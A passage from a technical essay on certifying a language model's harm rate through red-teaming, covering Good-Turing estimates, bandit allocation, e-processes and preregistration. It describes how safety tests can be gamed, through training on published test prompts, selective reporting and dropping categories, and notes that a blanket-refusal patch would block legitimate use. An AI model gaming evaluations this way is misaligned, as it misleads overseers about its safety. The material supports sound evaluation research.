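Software testers have a similar problem with undiscovered bugs. Many testers use fuzzing, in which a program feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to software to see what breaks. *STADS* (2018) treats fuzzing like a survey of species and uses the Good-Turing estimator to estimate what is still missing. If s kinds appear exactly once in n observations, s/n estimates the probability that the next observation will be of a new kind. The idea is that an observation whose kind appeared only once would have been new if it had come last.

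Suppose the 20,000 attempts in the running example produce 52 harmful outputs, and ten types of attack each produce only one of them. About 19% of further harmful outputs (10/52) should then come from a new type of attack. Each further attempt has a 0.05% chance (10/20,000) of discovering a new type.

*An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) proposes using s/n to decide when to release software and calls it a conservative upper bound, but it is an upper bound only on average. In the paper's simulation with 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, the mean estimate was 29.3% and the mean true value was 27.7%, but the estimate was at least as high as the true value in only 53% of runs. A 5% limit on false release requires a much higher percentage.

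Adding a margin of error makes the estimate safe but very coarse. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a bound for N independent observations. With probability at least 1 − γ, the estimate is wrong by no more than

1/N + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ)/N).

For 20,000 attempts and γ = 5%, this is 3.6 percentage points, and getting it below one point would take about 257,000 attempts. An ordinary upper limit on the rate of all harm is much tighter, and it also applies to new types, since they are part of that total. With 52 harmful outputs in 20,000 random attempts, the 95% limit is 0.33%. The Good-Turing estimate is more useful for judging how much harm would remain if a patch blocked every known type.

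The meaning of s/n also depends on who produces the sample. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas stress that s/n describes users if the reports come from users, but only the tool if they come from a fuzzer. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) makes a similar point about security, where the estimate covers an attacker with similar or fewer resources and a similar or less efficient fuzzer. For a red team, s/n predicts what the same team would find by continuing in the same way, so it leaves out attacks that nobody on the team would think of, however well they work.

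A team that never finds any harm has no types of harm to count, so its estimate is zero. Fuzzers avoid this problem by counting the paths that inputs take through the program, most of which are harmless. In one *STADS* example, the estimated chance of discovering a new path fell from 7 in a million after twelve hours to 0.8 in a million after a day. The paper uses this estimate as an upper bound on the chance that the next input reveals a vulnerability. A language model has no comparable list of paths.

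Adaptive search makes the estimate unreliable even for the team's own future results. Modern greybox fuzzers track which inputs reach new code and build later inputs from them, so the chance of finding a given error rises as the search goes on. In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) call this adaptive bias. They found that the standard estimators substantially understate the remaining risk, and that an engineer who trusts them might stop a campaign that should have run orders of magnitude longer. They also proposed new estimators that account for the bias.

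It is not yet known whether the bias fades with time. One proposal is to wait until the number of program parts seen exactly once equals the number seen exactly twice, on the theory that feedback contributes little by then. In *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026) plan to test this by comparing fuzzers with and without feedback, and by using artificial programs whose reachable code is known. They note that the bias might shrink, level off or grow again.

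In red-teaming bandits, following up on successful attacks can also distort the count of singletons. A tester who discovers a new type of successful attack usually tries variations of it at once, and after the second success that type is no longer a singleton. If this happened with every discovery, s would be zero, and so would the estimate of what remains to be found, even with types still undiscovered.

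Bandit theory can also represent an open list by assuming infinitely many arms and treating each new arm as a random draw from a "reservoir". Nobody can try every arm, so *Pure Exploration in Infinitely-Armed Bandit Models with Fixed-Confidence* (2018) replaces the goal of finding the best arm with finding one in the top fraction α. *Asymptotically Optimal Pure Exploration for Infinite-Armed Bandits* (2023) gives nearly optimal algorithms for both fixed confidence and fixed budgets.

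In red-teaming, the reservoir could be a program that generates new types of attack. If 1% of its types have harm rates at or above the threshold, a tester has to draw 299 types for a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Certifying that fewer than 1% of its types fail takes 314 types, because a failing type has a 5% chance of passing its test. With 299 clean attempts per type, that comes to almost 94,000 attempts. The result would cover only types that the program can generate, and people who invent attacks do not draw them at random from a reservoir.

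### Developers who test their own models

Developers usually decide which attacks to list, who carries them out and which results to publish, and they have a commercial interest in the outcome. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) argue in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* that competition between AI companies rewards fast release over careful evaluation. They also warn that companies can engineer good results on a known test, and cite Volkswagen's diesel emissions scandal.

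An e-process does not protect against poorly chosen attacks. If the testers use only attacks that the model already resists, every category clears and the 5% limit still holds. Training the model to refuse published test prompts has a similar effect, because the measured harm rate falls even if the model is no safer against new wording. Kaur therefore recommends that independent bodies keep unpublished test prompts under controlled access, and that developers report the gap between success rates for known and new families of attack.

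Selective reporting does break the limit. If a developer hires five firms to test the same failing model and publishes only the favourable reports, the chance of a pass rises from 5% to 23%, assuming the tests are independent. Dropping a category is even more effective. If the tenth category turns out to have a harm rate of 2%, the model fails to meet the standard with that category on the list but meets it once the category is removed.

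Preregistration makes both practices visible. Kaur proposes that developers publicly register the harm categories, the harm rates they aim to detect, the sampling strategy and the decision criteria before deciding on deployment. In software testing, Attanayake and colleagues published a study plan with their questions, methods and interpretation of each possible result before they had any results, so readers can check whether the final paper answers the same questions.

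A developer who uses e-processes can leave more open than in a traditional trial, including the number of attempts and the order of the categories. The registration still has to fix:

- the version of the model, with its filters
- the categories, and the rules for adding or splitting them
- how the testers draw prompts within each category
- the judge and the definition of harm
- the threshold, the error limit and the betting rule

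The betting rule belongs on the list because a developer could otherwise calculate the evidence under many bets afterwards and report only the highest value. The developer also has to register every test before its first attempt, or there will be no record of abandoned tests.

Preregistration cannot make a developer choose strong attacks. Kaur argues that better methods cannot remove the conflict of interest, and that independent evaluators should assess the design of a test as well as run it. But outsiders usually have less access to the system. In Vadlamani and colleagues' comparison of auditors, a company's own teams have full access to the model and its training, trusted third parties have partial access, and outside researchers can only send inputs and read outputs. An auditor with that little access may be unable to confirm which version of the model is answering. The developer could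 run the attempts on a fixed version while an outside body chooses the prompts, controls the judge and keeps the log.

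## A complete certification with 20,000 attempts

The plan below tests the model from the running example, which has a harm rate of 0.2% in nine categories and 0.8% in one, against the 1% threshold with a 5% limit on false release. It keeps the example's favourable assumptions that attempts are independent, harm rates are constant and the judge makes no errors.

### From plan to verdict

1. Register the plan before the first attempt. It names the model version and its filters, the ten categories, the prompt families in each, the judge, the 1% threshold, the 5% limit and the bets. It gives the whole 5% to this version, so a patch ends the test.
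2. For each attempt in a category, pick a prompt family at random from the full list, write one prompt from it, take one response and score it.
3. Begin with 451 attempts in every category, or 4,510 in all.
4. Keep two running numbers for each category, both starting at 1. A harmless output multiplies one by 1.0081 and the other by 1.0020. A harmful output multiplies them by 0.2 and 0.8. The category's evidence is the average of the two, which amounts to putting half the money on a rate of 0.2% and half on 0.8%. The category clears when its evidence reaches 20.
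5. Stop attacking any category that has cleared. Give the next batch of attempts to the category with the weakest evidence.
6. Keep a separate measure of evidence that each category is above the threshold, which doubles after a harmful output and shrinks by 1% after a harmless one.
7. Pass the model when all ten categories have cleared. Fail it when the average of the ten measures in step 6 reaches 20. If neither has happened after 20,000 attempts, report the model as unresolved.

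The opening batch has 451 attempts because that is the shortest run without a harmful output that clears a category with these bets. A category with one harmful output clears at attempt 650, one with two at 849 and one with three at 1,048, so each harmful output adds about 199 attempts.

In a typical run, about four of the nine easy categories clear in the opening batch. If the nine produce 13 harmful outputs between them, about the expected number, they all clear after about 6,650 attempts, leaving 13,350 for the tenth category. To clear at the end of the budget, the tenth must produce no more than 103 harmful outputs in 13,320 attempts. It would average about 107 at its true rate of 0.8%, and 133 at the threshold. It can also clear earlier if a stretch of attempts happens to produce few harmful outputs. The model passes about half of all tests, and nearly all the rest end unresolved.

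An unresolved verdict is weak evidence against a model, because it occurs about half the time when the tenth category has a rate of 0.8% and at least 90% of the time when the rate is exactly 1%.

A developer who publishes the result should give the counts for each category. Kaur proposes a reporting template that includes the unit of counting, the exact numbers of trials and harmful outputs, the number of responses per prompt, the correlation within clusters and a Clopper-Pearson limit. If the test allows early stopping, the developer should replace that limit with the upper limit from a confidence sequence.

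### What the bandit contributes

The order of the attempts doesn't affect whether a safe model passes. The number of attempts each category needs to clear depends only on that category's results, and the model passes if the ten numbers add up to 20,000 or less. The tester uses fewer attempts than with an even split only by stopping work on each category once it clears.

When the bets match the harm rates, this rule gives each easy category about 3% of the attempts on average and the tenth 71%. Kaufmann and colleagues derived the same split as the ideal one for a safe model, but the rule produces it without anyone having to calculate it.

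Choosing the next category well saves attempts when the model fails certification. Suppose the tenth category has a harm rate of 2%. After the opening batch it has the weakest evidence of safety, so step 5 concentrates attempts on it, and the model fails certification after about 5,500 attempts in total. A tester who finished the nine easy categories first would need about 8,100.

The evidence for each category must come only from attempts in that category. *Betting against the simulator* (2026) tested whether a simulator matched reality while Thompson sampling chose among three arms. When the simulator ran the same arm that Thompson sampling had chosen, an e-process raised false alarms in 2.8% of runs, compared with 39% for a t-test recalculated every ten steps. But when the simulator ran arms picked uniformly at random, the e-process raised a false alarm in every run. A red team would make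 a similar mistake if it let a bandit choose the categories and then compared the pooled harm rate with the rate expected from an equal mix of categories.

### The expected cost

With the ideal bet, a category takes ln 20 / KL(μ, τ) attempts to clear on average, where ln 20 is about 3.0.

| Category | Evidence gained per attempt | Average attempts to clear |
|---|---|---|
| Each of nine at 0.2% | 0.00481 | 622 |
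| The tenth at 0.8% | 0.000217 | 13,800 |
| All ten | | 19,400 |

With an even split of 2,000 attempts per category, the tenth category would gain about 0.43 of the 3.0 units it needs. It would clear in fewer than one test in 1,000, while the Clopper-Pearson test would pass it 19% of the time. The 0.8% bet is ideal for a long test but nearly useless in a short one, because a category needs at least 1,485 attempts to clear, even if none of the outputs are harmful.

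Real testers don't know the harm rates. If they divide the money between the two bets, the average total rises to as much as 23,900 attempts, which is more than the budget of 20,000.

These averages ignore overshoot, the amount by which the evidence exceeds 20 when the test stops. *agent-risk* accounts for overshoot in an upper bound on the average number of attempts such a test needs, by adding the gain from one harmless output to the 3.0 units required. In the running example, this adds fewer than 30 attempts to the total, because each harmless output raises the evidence by less than 1%.

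Overshoot can matter more in other tests. In an example from *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026), which uses exponentially distributed data, a test that stops at 20 has an actual error of only 4%. Stopping at 16 gives exactly 5% and needs 6.9% fewer observations on average. Fischer and Ramdas (2024), in *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot*, describe a more general remedy, which increases the multipliers during the test as much as the error limit allows. The improved test never stops later than the original. It would save almost nothing when certifying a low harm rate, but it could save more when proving that a category fails, because every harmful output doubles the evidence. For a category with a harm rate of 2%, overshoot can add as many as about 180 attempts to an average of 1,350.

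Luck has a far larger effect. Even with the ideal bet, the number of attempts that the 0.8% category needs has a standard deviation of about 10,900. The category clears within 4,500 attempts in 10% of runs and needs more than 27,000 in another 10%. A few very long runs pull the average well above the median of about 10,500. With ideal bets in every category, the model would pass within 20,000 attempts about two times in three, so an average just below the budget doesn't guarantee a verdict.

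### When the assumptions change

Each row of the next table changes one condition and keeps the ideal bets, so that the costs are comparable.

| Condition | Nine easy categories | The tenth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 5,600 | 13,800 | 19,400 |
| False-release limit of 0.8% | 9,000 | 22,300 | 31,300 |
| Design effect of 3.4 | 19,000 | 47,000 | 66,000 |
| Judge misses half of harmful outputs | 11,200 | 27,800 | 39,000 |
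| Error limit divided between two versions | 6,900 | 17,000 | 23,900 for each version |

A stricter error limit requires relatively few extra attempts. Under the assumptions used earlier, a developer who considers a false release 100 times as bad as a delay needs a limit of about 0.8%, which takes 61% more attempts. The number of attempts grows only logarithmically as the limit shrinks. Lowering the harm-rate threshold adds many more attempts. At the 0.1% threshold for MLCommons' top grade, a model with a tenth of the original harm rate in every category would need about 196,000.

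The design effect of 3.4 corresponds to 25 attempts per prompt family and a correlation of 0.1 between attempts in the same family. *Who Gets Named* measured a design effect of 5.9, which would bring the total to about 115,000 attempts.

Even 66,000 attempts are too few for a guarantee that holds under every pattern of correlation. That guarantee needs at least 299 clean families per category, which at 25 attempts per family comes to 74,750 attempts across all categories, even for a model that never produces harm. The plan avoids this by drawing a new family for each attempt, but writing enough good families may then be the main expense.

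If the judge misses half of the harm and raises no false alarms, the 1% threshold corresponds to an observed rate of 0.5%, and the tenth category's true rate of 0.8% corresponds to an observed 0.4%. The observed 0.4% should be compared with 0.5%, so the category is still below the threshold. Comparing the true 0.8% with the corrected 0.5% would wrongly make the category appear to fail. Comparing the observed 0.4% with the uncorrected 1% is more dangerous, because it makes about 1,300 attempts look sufficient and could pass a failing category.

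The correct comparison needs

ln 20 / KL(0.4%, 0.5%) ≈ 27,800

attempts for the tenth category, twice as many as with a perfect judge. The easy categories, now at 0.1% against 0.5%, need about 1,250 each.

This calculation assumes that the tester knows the miss rate exactly. Feng and colleagues call the loss from having to estimate a judge's error rates the "Oracle Gap", which is large for a category near the threshold. With FAR.AI's judge, a careful tester must lower the threshold as if the miss rate were at its upper limit of 29.3%, even if the measured 23.6% is correct. That brings the threshold closer to the tenth category's observed rate. If the tester also uses half of the 5% error limit to bound the miss rate, the tenth category alone needs about 54,000 attempts. More human labels would reduce this number and would probably cost less than the extra attacks.

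If the developer changes the model after 10,000 attempts, the evidence for the new version starts again at 1. Dividing the 5% error probability equally between the two versions raises the evidence each category needs from 20 to 40, and the average number of attempts needed rises to 23,900. If the harm rates are unchanged, the remaining 10,000 attempts would almost certainly be too few to resolve the new version.

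*Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) uses a similar structure to control the risk of deployed language models. It runs separate e-processes in successive periods, each with its own share of the error limit. Its proof that the method rarely certifies an unsafe setting assumes that, within a period, a setting that has become safe stays safe. The corresponding rule for red-teaming is to start a new test after any change that might raise a harm rate, even if the developer doesn't call it a patch.

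### Ways to reach a verdict

A developer facing an unresolved result can run more attempts, make a weaker claim or improve the model. The table gives the average number of attempts each option needs with ideal bets, assuming that the developer registers each option before testing.

| Option | Average attempts | What the developer gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the claim and extend the budget | 19,400 | Time and money |
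| Merge all ten categories | 760 | Any limit on a single category |
| Merge the tenth with one easy category | 6,900 | Separate limits for those two |
| Drop the tenth category | 5,600 | Any claim about it |
| Reduce the tenth category's rate to 0.4% | 6,900 | Earlier evidence, and perhaps some usefulness |
| Raise the threshold to 1.2% | 8,100 | Part of the safety standard |

Running more attempts keeps the whole claim intact. With ideal bets, the model would have about an 80% chance of passing on a budget of 25,000 attempts and about 90% on 33,000. The evidence carries over, so the developer can wait for an unresolved result before deciding whether to extend the budget. If this model is unresolved after 20,000 attempts, it has roughly a 40% chance of passing within the next 5,000. In practice, though, the developer can't know these odds, because they depend on the tenth category's true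 rate. If that rate is 1%, most of the extra money will be wasted.

Merging categories saves the most attempts, but it gives up the most important part of the claim, that every category is below the threshold. An equal mix of all ten has a harm rate of 0.26%, which clears a 1% threshold after about 760 attempts. But a model whose tenth category had a harm rate of 8% would also meet the merged standard, with an average of 0.98%. Merging the tenth category with only one other reduces this problem, but the tenth could still have a rate of up to 1.8% if the other stayed at 0.2%. MLCommons grades systems both overall and on each hazard, which keeps a weak category visible. A developer who has only enough attempts for the merged test should at least publish the counts for each category.

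Dropping the tenth category is more open than hiding it in an average, as long as the omission is stated in the certificate. Because this category is the most likely to be a problem, dropping it makes sense only if the developer blocks that use of the model entirely or has other evidence about it.

Raising the threshold from 1% to 1.2% doubles the tenth category's gap, from 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points, and reduces the number of attempts the category needs from 13,800 to 3,900. If the 1% figure was only a convention, 1.2% may be just as defensible, though the developer has to make that argument before testing. After an unresolved result, the developer can publish whatever upper limit the confidence sequence supports, such as 1.2%, but the model still hasn't met the 1% standard.

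Mitigation is the only option that makes the model safer. Halving the tenth category's rate to 0.4% reduces the attempts it needs from 13,800 to about 1,300, so a modest improvement in the model helps more than a large increase in the budget. If the plan allowed for two versions and the developer patched the model after 10,000 attempts, the new version would need about 8,500 attempts on average and would usually pass with the 10,000 remaining. If the patch's only effect was to turn some answers to single-prompt attacks into refusals, categories that had already cleared would stay cleared, and the tenth would need about 1,600 new attempts.

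The harm-rate test doesn't measure how a patch affects ordinary use. A patch that made the model refuse everything in the tenth category would pass the test quickly, but it could make the model useless for legitimate questions on the same subject. A developer therefore needs to test harmless prompts as well as certify the harm rate. *PatchBench* (2026) includes such prompts in its evaluation of activation patching, which changes a model's internal representations while it runs to suppress a particular unsafe behaviour. The benchmark starts from failures the model has shown and checks two groups of nearby prompts: harmful variants, such as paraphrases or translations, that the patch should also block, and harmless prompts with similar wording or structure that the model should still answer.
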